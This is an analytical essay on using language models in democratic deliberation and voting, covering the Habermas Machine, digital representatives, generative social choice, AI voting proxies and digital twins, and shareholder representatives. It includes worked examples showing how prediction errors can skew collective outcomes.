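Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. In each of 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random as mediator, trained them, and offered a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The mediators were amateurs. They also wrote shorter texts, but the machine's statements still received more endorsement after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

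The predictions seem to account for much of the system's success. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that when the researchers removed parts of the system, the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. The small reward model also outperformed a much larger general-purpose model, mainly because it had been trained on people's rankings for this task.

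The critiques also helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment everybody wrote critiques, but the machine wrote some of the revised statements without using them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members for and against a position, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. A sample of 200 people that matched the British population gave similar results.

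The researchers measured minorities' influence by placing each text on a line from clear agreement to clear disagreement and estimating how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These are averages, and a machine that gave the minority a weight of 0.58 in half of the groups and zero in the rest would also average 0.29. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for guarantees of minority influence that hold for every possible group.

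Errors in the predicted rankings could also be unfair to particular people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot. People who write in non-standard English, or who struggle to put their views into words, may get less accurate rankings and therefore less influence. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could ask participants for clarification when a prediction is uncertain, or show everyone their predicted ranking so that they can correct it. The second remedy looks safer because a model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence, as it did for the smaller group in the Polis example.

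A more fundamental objection is that a machine built to maximize agreement has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. The system's statements are proposals that participants can criticize, approve or reject, and Tessler and colleagues don't intend it to produce binding policies on its own.

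Participants still have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes agents that deliberate on their users' behalf, identifies this as the main limit on such discussions.

### Digital representatives

A model that can predict how people would rank statements might also be able to write their critiques for them. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, using data from the Habermas Machine experiments. The data covered 2,290 participants and 1,662 episodes, each a discussion of one question by three to five people. They trained language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write a participant's critique of the draft statement. The models replaced participants only in this step, and people still wrote the initial opinions.

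A model wrote each critique from the question, the participant's opinion on it and the draft statement. It did best when it also received the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Adding only demographic details instead worked much worse. No participant or question appeared in both the training data and the test data, so a model could not simply have memorized a participant's views.

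Jarrett and colleagues then ask what makes a good representative. One answer is that it should write exactly what the person would have written. They argue that this demands too much, because spelling and style may have no effect on the result. It can also demand too little, because small differences may add up over several rounds. They propose to judge representatives by outcomes instead. A representative is good if the mechanism, here the mediator that writes the revised statement, produces outcomes that are on average worth as much to the participants as the outcomes they would have reached themselves. In symbols, the measure is

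$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour of the real group, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the behaviour of the same group with one or more members replaced. $\tau$ is the mechanism, and $f(\pi,\tau)$ is the distribution of outcomes $\omega$ it produces from the group's behaviour. $Q(\omega)$ lists the payoff of an outcome to each participant, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two averages. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and zero means the representatives are equivalent to the people. The standard is strict because taking the maximum requires the payoffs to match for every mechanism and payoff function under consideration.

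Expected payoffs fell little or not at all when trained representatives replaced one participant or the whole group, while untrained models caused a significant loss. In a second test, the language model PaLM 2 compared the resulting statements with those based on the real critiques. Even the worst representative scored only 13 percentage points below the ceiling when it replaced one participant, but the gap grew to 30 points when it replaced everyone.

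### An objection that disappears

Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. They suspect that this, rather than the quality of the representatives, explains the small gap for a single replacement.

Suppose five neighbours discuss the draft "Keep the bus lane for a year, then review it." Four of them want the city to publish punctuality figures. The fifth, Rosa, uses a wheelchair and writes that the lane has removed the only parking space from which she can reach her front door. The mediator disregards her critique as an outlier and adds a sentence about punctuality figures. If a digital representative instead writes in Rosa's place that it agrees with the draft, the mediator adds the same sentence and all five payoffs stay the same. The gap is zero, so the representative passes the test even though it reported the opposite of what Rosa thinks.

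This works for any participant whose contribution doesn't affect the outcome. If a mediator ignored everybody, every possible representative would count as perfect. The definition guards against this by taking the maximum over a set of mechanisms. If the set included a mediator that lists every objection, Rosa's representative would fail. But the experiment used only one mediator and one way of scoring payoffs, so there was nothing to take the maximum over. Its result applies only to that mediator, and a city that switched to one more responsive to what participants say would have to repeat the test.

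A sample critique in the paper shows that a model representing a participant can omit that participant's objection. One participant accepted a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The trained 1B model left out this worry and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured the nuances well. The 30B model included the worry in its critique.

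The payoffs are the other weak point, because no participant rated the statements that resulted from the substitutions. Instead, a model with 1 billion parameters predicted how much each person would agree with them. If the model can't infer from Rosa's opinion that the parking space matters to her, it will give the same score to a statement that restores the space and one that leaves it out. The representatives, the mediator and the payoff model are all versions of the same language model, Chinchilla, so they may well make mistakes about the same people.

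Replacing the whole group is a better test, since the mediator can't treat every critique as an outlier. In that test, the trained 30B model did notably better than the others, with PaLM 2 as the judge. It may be a good representative, but only the participants' own ratings could confirm that. Jarrett and colleagues agree that human endorsement is the firmest basis for any such claim. They present the representatives as a tool for simulating decision procedures before people use those procedures, and do not advocate substituting models for people in real decisions.

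### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine searches for one statement that suits the whole group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, assume that one statement may not be enough. Their process produces a slate, a short list of statements that together should represent each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, some voting rules are guaranteed to treat groups proportionally, but these guarantees normally assume a fixed list of candidates. Here, the candidates are all the statements that anyone could write.

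The process learns about people's preferences only by asking a language model two kinds of question. A discriminative query asks how much person $i$ would like statement $\alpha$, which is endorsement prediction with a degree of agreement in place of a probability. Its answer is the person's utility, $u_i(\alpha)$. A generative query asks for a new statement that would suit a set of people $S$:

$$\text{Gen}(S, r) = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \max{}_{(r)}\,\{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}.$$

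The expression $\max_{(r)}$ means the $r$-th highest value. If five people rate a statement 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, its third-highest utility is 3. Setting $r$ to 1 selects a statement that one person loves, whatever the others think. Setting $r$ to the number of people in the set selects the statement that maximizes the least satisfied person's utility, which is often a bland statement that everyone can accept.

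With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement should represent $n/k$ people. The process first uses a generative query to find the statement whose $(n/k)$-th highest utility among all participants is greatest. It then uses discriminative queries to identify the $n/k$ people who like that statement most, assigns them to it, and sets them aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining people.

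Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation. Under this condition, a group of at least $n/k$ people is big enough to deserve a statement. If all of its members would rate the same statement at some level $\theta$ or higher, then at least one of them is matched to a statement that they rate at $\theta$ or higher.

Suppose there were such a group. At the start of the round in which the process matched its first member, the whole group was still unmatched, so the statement they agree on was available, with at least $n/k$ people rating it $\theta$ or higher. The process picked a statement that did at least as well, so everyone matched in that round rates their statement $\theta$ or higher. This includes the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

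The proof assumes that the model answers every query correctly. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the accuracy of the answers to be tested by experiments. They see this separation as an advantage because the theorem stays the same as models improve. One practical problem is that a generative query has to include every participant's text, so it grows with the number of participants. They show that no process with a manageable number of queries can avoid this in general. But if people's preferences have enough structure, a random sample of participants is very likely to be enough.

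They tested the complete process on abortion policy. A hundred American residents described their views in their own words, and the process condensed these into five statements. A new sample of 100 residents then judged the statements. With this sample divided into five equal groups, one for each statement, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented.

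This is stronger evidence than Jarrett and colleagues' payoffs, because real people gave the ratings. But it tests the slate, not the predictions about individuals. The second survey went to different people, so it could not show whether the model had wrongly predicted the views of anyone in the first sample.

### Ten people and two statements

An example shows how the guarantee depends on the predictions. A slate of two statements is meant to represent ten people, so each statement should represent five. Five of the ten work early shifts. Each person would rate a statement 2 if it captures their view, 1 if they could live with it, and 0 if they reject it. The model has to predict these ratings from other things they have written, and two of the early-shift workers have written mostly about cutting public spending.

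| Statement | Shift workers, real ratings | Shift workers, predicted | Other five, real and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run an early bus to the industrial park" | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Keep the bus lane" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| "Local transport should work for everyone" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With the real ratings, the process picks the early bus and the bus lane, and all ten people get a statement that captures their view. With the predicted ratings, it picks the bus lane first and matches it with the five people who aren't shift workers. Among the remaining five, the shift workers, the fifth-highest predicted rating is 0 for the early bus and 1 for the vague statement about transport, so the process picks the vague statement second.

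The five shift workers are half of the participants and agree completely, yet the slate leaves out their statement. The slate violates balanced justified representation because all five would rate the early bus statement 2 but are matched to a statement they rate 1. This happens even though the model got 28 of its 30 predictions right. Anyone who checked the guarantee using the predicted ratings would wrongly conclude that the slate satisfies it.

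Either error alone would have been enough, because the process depends on the lowest of the five ratings. A rule that added up the ratings would still have chosen the early bus, by 6 to 5. Using the lowest rating protects the least satisfied member of a group, but it also makes the result sensitive to a mistake about any one member.

In 2025 Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the framework in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They prove guarantees that still hold, in a weaker form, when the model's answers are only approximately right, and they let the organizers limit the total length of the slate. These guarantees are an improvement when all the errors are small, but they don't help the shift workers, because the two errors about them are as large as the scale allows. Asking all ten people to rate each of the three statements would serve the shift workers better, though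 this is feasible only when there are few candidates.

### Endorsement and stance

Researchers can check a system's group statement by asking the group's members whether they endorse it, or by using stance detection to see whether it takes the same side as most of the opinions that went into it. The two checks can give very different results.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used the second in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse. GPT-4o labelled 1,690 opinion texts as agreeing with a policy proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. A smaller classifier learned to reproduce the labels, which it did with 98% accuracy on 600 new texts. Gudiño-Rosero then used the classifier to find the majority position on each question, defined as the label shared by more than half of the opinions. Most cases without a clear majority counted as ambiguous.

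By this standard, 56.22% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match the majority position. Three ordinary language models had similar rates, between 55.95% and 63.11%. Choosing one of the three labels at random would fail to match about 67% of the time, so the machine appears to do little better than chance. Yet participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiments generally endorsed its statements. In two thirds of the rounds, they reported that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did.

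Errors by the classifier may explain part of the difference. Its 98% accuracy was measured against GPT-4o's labels, which the people who wrote the opinions never confirmed. It was also trained on individual opinions and then applied to group statements, which are about twice as long and usually more qualified. But even a perfect classifier would disagree with the participants quite often, because the two checks measure different things.

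Suppose three of five neighbours want to keep the bus lane and two want it gone, so the majority position is "agree". The table compares three possible group statements.

| Group statement | Stance | Matches the majority? | Members who endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the bus lane." | Agree | Yes | 3 |
| "Keep it for a year, publish punctuality figures, then vote again." | Ambiguous | No | 5 |
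| "Local transport should work for everyone." | Ambiguous | No | 5 |

The first statement passes the stance check and leaves two people out. The second is a sensible compromise, but the classifier may well label it ambiguous, which would count as a mismatch. So a high mismatch rate could mean that a system is good at finding compromises. Gudiño-Rosero doesn't use the rate to rank systems. The thesis is about attacks that manipulate group statements, and the check removes statements that didn't match the majority's position even before any attack.

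Endorsement can mislead as well. All five neighbours endorse the third statement because it commits them to nothing, and a council that receives it learns nothing about the bus lane. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that in large groups, selecting for endorsement could produce this kind of short, bland text. In the table, the compromise and the platitude have the same label and the same number of endorsements, so the council can't distinguish them even by using both checks. It would also need to know where the five neighbours now stand on the lane. Tessler and colleagues asked their participants for their positions before and after each session, and a council could publish the neighbours' answers to the same question next to the statement.

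## Letting a digital twin choose policies or cast votes

The Habermas Machine uses predictions to decide which statements people read, and people then cast their own votes. Under proposals for voting proxies, people would no longer vote themselves on some or all decisions. A citizen would describe her views to a digital twin, which would then choose between policies or cast her vote on questions she may never look at.

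### The case for a political proxy

César Hidalgo introduced augmented democracy in 2018 as a middle ground between electing representatives and voting on everything directly. Parties offer bundles of policies, so a voter who likes one party's tax plans and another's housing plans has to give up one of them. These bundles exist because few people have time to judge every proposal separately. Hidalgo would give that work to a software agent that knows the voter's preferences, so she would no longer need a party to bundle policies for her.

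Turnout in direct democracy tends to be low when citizens have to vote themselves. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018), an early argument for "voting avatars" that debate and vote on each citizen's behalf, cites an electronic vote in Madrid on renovating a major square, in which only 8% of eligible voters took part.

Under Hidalgo's scheme for augmented democracy, each citizen controls her own agent instead of electing a single AI politician. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis develops the idea, adds that many companies compete to supply language models, so people could switch if they suspected a supplier of manipulation. Voters have so far declined to elect an AI politician. An "AI Mayor" who stood in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, got 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

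Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make a related case in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They argue that we have representatives because we can't all be in the room, and that elections give those representatives only coarse signals about what voters want. Ballot initiatives are too rigid to make up for this, because a popular idea can fail when its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may have to wait years to try again. With AI proxies, a ballot could have hundreds of questions, more than two options for each, and no fixed date. In the most radical version, millions of proxies debate and vote in one legislature, and their owners vote in person on whatever they care about most.

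Schneier and Sanders don't think this would feel very strange. Most parents care about their children's schooling but have never read the textbooks, and they already leave that choice to institutions they rarely deal with. Poorer people vote less often, so giving everyone a proxy could make representation more equal. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations, although animals and unborn people couldn't confirm that a proxy was right.

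### When the proxy should ask

Under Schneier and Sanders' plan, a proxy votes without consulting its owner when her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and otherwise asks her. It can also predict her answer to a new question and check the prediction with her, which shows both of them how reliable it is. Each owner decides how often it asks her.

Suppose a ballot has 200 questions. A perfectly calibrated proxy asks its owner about the 50 on which it is least confident and answers the other 150 itself, with an average confidence of 95%. About seven or eight of those 150 votes will be wrong, and she won't know which. Spot checks offer only limited protection. If the proxy gets her answer wrong on one question in ten, ten random checks will find no errors about 35% of the time. They will also miss a weakness in any subject that the ten questions don't cover.

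Schneier and Sanders think the most fundamental problem is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. A twin trained before the deliberative poll in Dallas, for instance, would probably have missed the shift in Republicans' views on refugees. Schneier and Sanders write, "The act of doing democracy makes democracy work." Citizens who left learning and debating to their proxies could lose the habit, and if they came to believe a proxy's account of their preferences, they could lose their own convictions too.

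### Sixty-seven policies in Brazil

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They used data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers chose between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. There were 2,211 possible pairs, and the 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

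The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. They trained six language models on the choices of one half and had them predict the choices of the other. A training example might describe a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro, and record that he preferred curbing tax evasion to privatizing more state-owned companies. The training adjusted only a fraction of each model's parameters, which kept the computation low.

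LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick the proposal from Lula's programme and conservatives the one from Bolsonaro's. They broke the results down by the participant's side and the candidate's programme, and the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For instance, when left-wing participants chose between a proposal of Lula's and one that wasn't his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the bundle rule can't make a prediction.

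So citizens' preferences do cut across party lines, and the models captured some of that. But the bundle rule is easy to beat because it doesn't account for some proposals being popular with everyone. As with the Polis experiment, a better baseline would use popularity alone, always picking whichever proposal had won more often among the training participants. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the models had learned about individuals.

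In this test, a model received only a participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and none of their other choices. The paper calls such agents personalized digital twins, though two participants with the same profile would get the same predictions.

All six models predicted choices better for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and better for college-educated participants than for others. Balancing the numbers from each group didn't remove these gaps. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Without training, they always chose the first proposal. Even with training, some chose the same proposal in fewer than 70% of cases when the two were swapped. Swissinfo reports a similar problem in an experiment at ETH Zurich, where the AI's votes shifted with the order of projects on the list.

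### Estimating what the group wants

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo's other question was whether predicted choices improve an estimate of what all 267 participants wanted. They measured a proposal's popularity by its win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times participants chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$, then

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}.$$

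The researchers calculated the win rates from a small random sample of participants and compared them with the win rates in the full data, using $R^2$, the squared correlation between the two. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, gave an $R^2$ of about 30%. They then used the models to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, about 50 people, and added these predictions to the sample, which raised $R^2$ to about 75%. With an initial sample of 25%, adding predictions raised $R^2$ by 7 to 10 percentage points.

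In a further test, GPT-3.5 also received some of each person's own choices, and the gain was larger. This test comes closest to using twins like those in the Stanford and Columbia studies, but it measures only how well the twins recover the group's ranking. In the original test, the choice of demographic facts made little difference, as one would expect if the models mainly supplied general knowledge about which policies people like.

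The improvement would help a pollster with 13 respondents. It is weaker support for letting the twins decide, because with an $R^2$ of 75%, proposals of similar popularity could easily be ranked in the wrong order. The participants were also volunteers, so the result doesn't show what Brazilians in general wanted.

The six models are now several generations old. In a 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero reprints the results without repeating the experiment on newer models, and concludes that language models "are not ready for deployment in full-fledged augmented democracy systems". Newer models would probably be more accurate, though not necessarily better at telling individuals apart, as the Stanford twins showed.

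The thesis then models parties instead of citizens, using agents built from Swiss lawmakers' parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party deliberate about twelve bills that later went to a popular vote. Their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal viewpoints than its official communications did, mainly for parties on the left and in the centre.

### Proxies for people who stay away

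*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), a more recent test with individual voters, examines whether AI representatives could stand in for people who abstain. The latest version tests six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which are also no longer current.

The researchers used data from American national elections from 2012 to 2020 and from City Idea, a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in which residents of the Swiss town of Aarau voted on how to spend part of the town's budget. They gave the models a profile of each voter, with demographic details, political interests and, for City Idea, priorities such as green projects or care for the elderly. The models then filled in that person's ballot. The researchers scored each ballot by comparing it with the real one, one pair of options at a time.

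On this measure, agreement between the models' ballots and people's was 84.5% in the American elections, where a voter picks one of two candidates. It was 28% in a survey version of City Idea and 5.7% in the actual vote, which had many more projects. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal data did slightly better than the language models. The models' choices were also less consistent than people's when the same voter filled in different types of ballot, such as approving some projects or distributing ten points among them. People's choices were 97% consistent, while the models' were between 71% and 76% consistent.

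The AI ballots reproduced the real collective results much more closely than they matched individual ballots, and how closely depended on the counting rule. The usual rule, which the paper calls utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of votes, skipping any that the remaining money can't cover. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With equal shares and a similar proportional rule, Phragmén's, the AI ballots reproduced the real outcome with an average consistency of 69.9%, which the researchers put at 31.6% higher than with the greedy rule.

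Suppose ten residents have €100,000 to spend. Nobody approves both the benches and the bike stands. One resident approves only the playground, but her proxy approves the benches instead.

| Project | Cost | Real votes | Votes with her proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New playground | €90,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Benches | €40,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Bike stands | €40,000 | 4 | 4 |

With the real votes, the greedy rule funds the playground and has no money left for anything else. With the proxy's error on one ballot, it funds the benches first, can no longer afford the playground, and funds the bike stands instead. Under equal shares, each resident controls €10,000. The playground's six supporters have only €60,000 between them, which is too little to fund it. The benches and the bike stands win with or without the error.

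Majumdar and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. Cheap and medium-priced projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters and used no AI, 84% of the winners stayed the same. They also warn that equal shares looks better in the comparison because it produces more winners. Its advantage shrinks to 22.8% when they compare equal numbers of winners.

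A counting rule that tolerates errors is a sensible safeguard for a city that uses proxies, but it hides mistakes like the one on this resident's ballot.

To simulate abstention, Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify voters with weak digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions, and removed their ballots. AI representatives then voted in place of up to 75% of these voters. Under the voting rule called equal shares, proxies for the less engaged recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency with the original result than proxies for randomly chosen voters. They mostly brought back projects that had lost only because their supporters were missing.

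The researchers could tell what a proxy should have chosen because all of these "abstainers" had actually voted. Real abstainers may want different things, and they haven't filled in the survey, which the models relied on heavily. Leaving out people's project priorities reduced consistency by 18.1%, more than any other omission. Listing those priorities so that a proxy can represent them might take residents almost as much effort as voting.

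Majumdar and colleagues would limit AI proxies for abstainers to a temporary role, with the aim of getting people to vote themselves. They exclude people who abstain on purpose, since a proxy vote would override that decision.

### When errors lean one way

Defenders of voting proxies can point out that some voters already misread the ballot or tick the wrong box, and that these errors largely cancel out in a large electorate. A proxy's errors might also cancel out, but that depends on which voters it gets wrong.

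Suppose proxies vote for 100,000 people on a proposal that 51% of them support, and the proxies get 10% of the votes wrong. If the errors are random, 5,100 of the 51,000 supporters count as opponents and 4,900 of the 49,000 opponents count as supporters. Recorded support falls to 50.8%, and the proposal still passes. If the proxies misread 12% of supporters and 8% of opponents, the overall error rate is still about 10%, but recorded support falls to 48.8% and the proposal fails.

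| Share misread | Supporters counted against | Opponents counted in favour | Counted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 51.0% |
| 10% of each side | 5,100 | 4,900 | 50.8% |
| 11% of supporters, 9% of opponents | 5,610 | 4,410 | 49.8% |
| 12% of supporters, 8% of opponents | 6,120 | 3,920 | 48.8% |

In general, if true support is $s$ and the proxies misread a share $a$ of supporters and $b$ of opponents, the counted support is

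$$s' = s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b.$$

When both rates equal $e$, this becomes $s' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(s-\tfrac{1}{2})$. Equal error rates shrink the majority but on average can't reverse it, as long as the proxies are right more than half the time. Chance can still reverse it in a small electorate. With 1,000 voters instead of 100,000, random errors of 10% would overturn a 51% majority about one time in five. A larger electorate removes that risk, but one-sided errors would still leave the proposal without a majority, even with ten million voters.

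The Brazilian experiment suggests one way such errors could arise. All six models were worse at predicting conservatives, so a proposal with mostly conservative supporters could lose more votes from wrong predictions than it gains from them. The six models came from five developers, so switching suppliers would not have helped.

Another possible cause is a model's own tendency to vote a certain way. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine language models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the questions, whatever the political direction of the proposal. The models gave their own answers, so the study doesn't measure errors by personal proxies. But the Columbia twins tended to stay close to their model's default answers. If a proxy built on one of the two models that mostly voted no did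 the same, it would vote against change when it lacked information about its owner.

Testing the model beforehand might not reveal the problem. In the same study, a model's position on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, didn't predict how it voted on the referendums. The language of the question could also change the vote. The models' consistency across languages ranged from 50% to 98%, so the proxies of a German speaker and a French speaker with identical views might vote differently.

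If officials knew both error rates, they could correct the total by solving the equation for $s$. In the last row of the table, (0.488 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.08) gives back 0.51. To learn the rates, they would have to ask a sample of real people how they want to vote on this proposal. Even with 1,000 supporters in the sample, a measured error rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is too wide for a vote this close. Even after the correction, 10,040 people would have a recorded vote they didn't want.

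### Twins first, citizens afterwards

Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* describes a design that lets people catch such errors, proposed by Hans Gersbach, an economist at ETH Zurich, and his colleague César Martinelli. Every citizen has a "Digital Twin Citizen" that learns her political views and ethical values over time. In a referendum, the twins vote first. The authorities publish the result, which isn't binding, and after a public debate the citizens cast their own votes.

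Martinelli sees this mainly as a way to help local democracy. Voters in Switzerland and California often have to decide local questions that the media barely cover. The first round would work like a survey of informed citizens, and people would then have to add whatever the twins had missed, including their own emotions.

*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) offers some support for voting twice. In its simulations, AI agents with different preferences and information reached the informed majority decision more often when they held a public, non-decisive vote before the final one than when they voted only once. But each agent had its own information, and its first vote passed some of it on to the others. A million twins that run on one model and read the same sources would have much less information to share. Their result might look like a million independent opinions, and voters who trusted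 it would repeat the model's mistakes. Assessment Voting, another of Gersbach's ideas, avoids this problem by letting a representative random sample of real citizens vote first.

The outcome also depends on what happens when people don't vote in the second round. Swissinfo writes that citizens can "adjust the preliminary choice", which could mean that the twin's choice stands if they do nothing. Suppose it does, and the twins' votes show 48.8% support for a proposal when actual support is 51%. If a representative 40% of citizens check their twin's vote and correct any errors, support rises only to 49.7% and the proposal still fails. More than 54% of citizens would have to check for it to pass, and many referendums have lower turnout than that. If the twin's choice is instead discarded when a citizen doesn't vote, only people's own votes count and the first round is purely advisory.

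The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* put up for public discussion a text that goes further, imagining a future in which the twin votes in the citizen's place. The twin first sends her a message explaining how it will vote and why. She can correct the decision or change the criteria behind it at any time, but the twin votes even if she never opens the message.

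When Swissinfo reported on their plan, Gersbach and Martinelli had not yet submitted a scientific paper on it, and Gersbach said that reliable twins would need considerable research. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy*, he is leading a project on this from 2026 to 2031. The team plans to build a voting assistant that citizens can question and outsiders can audit. It also plans to study "voting twice", in which the citizen's own vote is final, through experiments and, if possible, pilots around Swiss referendums.

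### Shareholder votes

Mutual fund managers already vote at company meetings on behalf of the many small investors who hold shares through their funds, usually without knowing what those investors want. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI representative for each investor should inform that vote, but they have not tested the idea.

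Large fund companies have tried to involve investors by letting them pick a voting policy from a short menu, such as one that favours environmental and social goals. In a Vanguard pilot, only 2% of eligible investors opted in. Another proposal would have an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors write guidelines for the manager, but this would leave out almost all investors.

Under Fulay and colleagues' plan, the investor does the instructing. She answers questions about her background and her views on likely topics, explains her reasons in her own words, and can update all this before a particular meeting. A language model then estimates the probability $\pi_i$ that investor $i$ would support a proposal. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money, $v_i$, and adds them up:

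$$\text{estimated support} = \sum_i v_i\,\pi_i.$$

The fund casts the vote, and it can either divide its shares in proportion to this estimate or cast all of them with the majority. It can also round each investor's probability to a yes or a no before adding, which can change how it votes. For example, three investors might own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, with probabilities of supporting a proposal of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.1. Adding the probabilities, weighted by ownership, gives 47.5% support, so a fund that votes with the majority votes no. Rounding them first gives 80% support, so it votes yes.

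Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. Her current answers can't confirm such a prediction of her considered judgment. They recognize this difficulty and suggest showing her the reasoned outcome so that she can accept or reject it.

| | Twins vote first | Geneva's vision | Shareholder proposal |
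|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs | The citizen, as the twin learns her views | The citizen, by setting criteria | The investor, by answering questions |
| Who casts the deciding vote | The citizen | The twin | The fund |
| What happens if the person does nothing | Depends on whether the twin's choice lapses | The twin's vote counts | The model's estimate counts |

A strong argument for the shareholder proposal is that fund managers currently know so little about what investors want. A model that is wrong about one investor in four may still serve investors better than a manager who has asked none of them. Investors who dislike the arrangement can also sell and move to another fund, which is easier than leaving an electorate. But investors who have never looked at the settings have hardly authorised anyone to vote for them, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that AI representatives may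 give the 98% who didn't opt in another reason not to pay attention.

It is unclear who would be responsible for errors. Fulay and colleagues say the law is uncertain, because financial regulation is written for human decision-makers and algorithmic decisions are hard to contest. In one of their examples, an investor generally supports climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in. Suppose her representative misses the exception, and the fund votes for a costly climate proposal at her own employer. The manager followed the agreed procedure, the supplier's model may be accurate for most investors, and she answered the questions herself. Fulay and colleagues want representatives to notify investors of each decision and explain it, so that investors can correct mistakes. If the notice reaches her after the meeting, her correction will apply only to later votes.

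## Habermolt, where agents deliberate for their users

Notices like those that Fulay and colleagues propose help only if people read them and correct the mistakes. Habermolt, a public platform launched in 2026, offers some evidence on how often people do this. Each user has an AI agent that learns their views in conversation and then represents them in written deliberations with other people's agents. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, two software engineers, built the platform in Cape Town during a research fellowship. A directory entry lists Michiel Bakker, who also worked on the Habermas Machine, as one of their supervisors. Topics at launch included whether employees should own their agents and whether democracy was a mistake.

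### From an interview to a group statement

One deliberation on the platform is about whether to ban social media for children under 15. A hypothetical user, Nadia, thinks her 13-year-old son's phone is ruining his sleep, but she dislikes the idea of the state deciding what teenagers may do online.

Nadia's agent begins by interviewing her. Its instructions are to chat casually, ask one question at a time, and save anything meaningful about her values to a written profile, which serves as its memory. She can read and edit this profile. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it is confident it can represent her.

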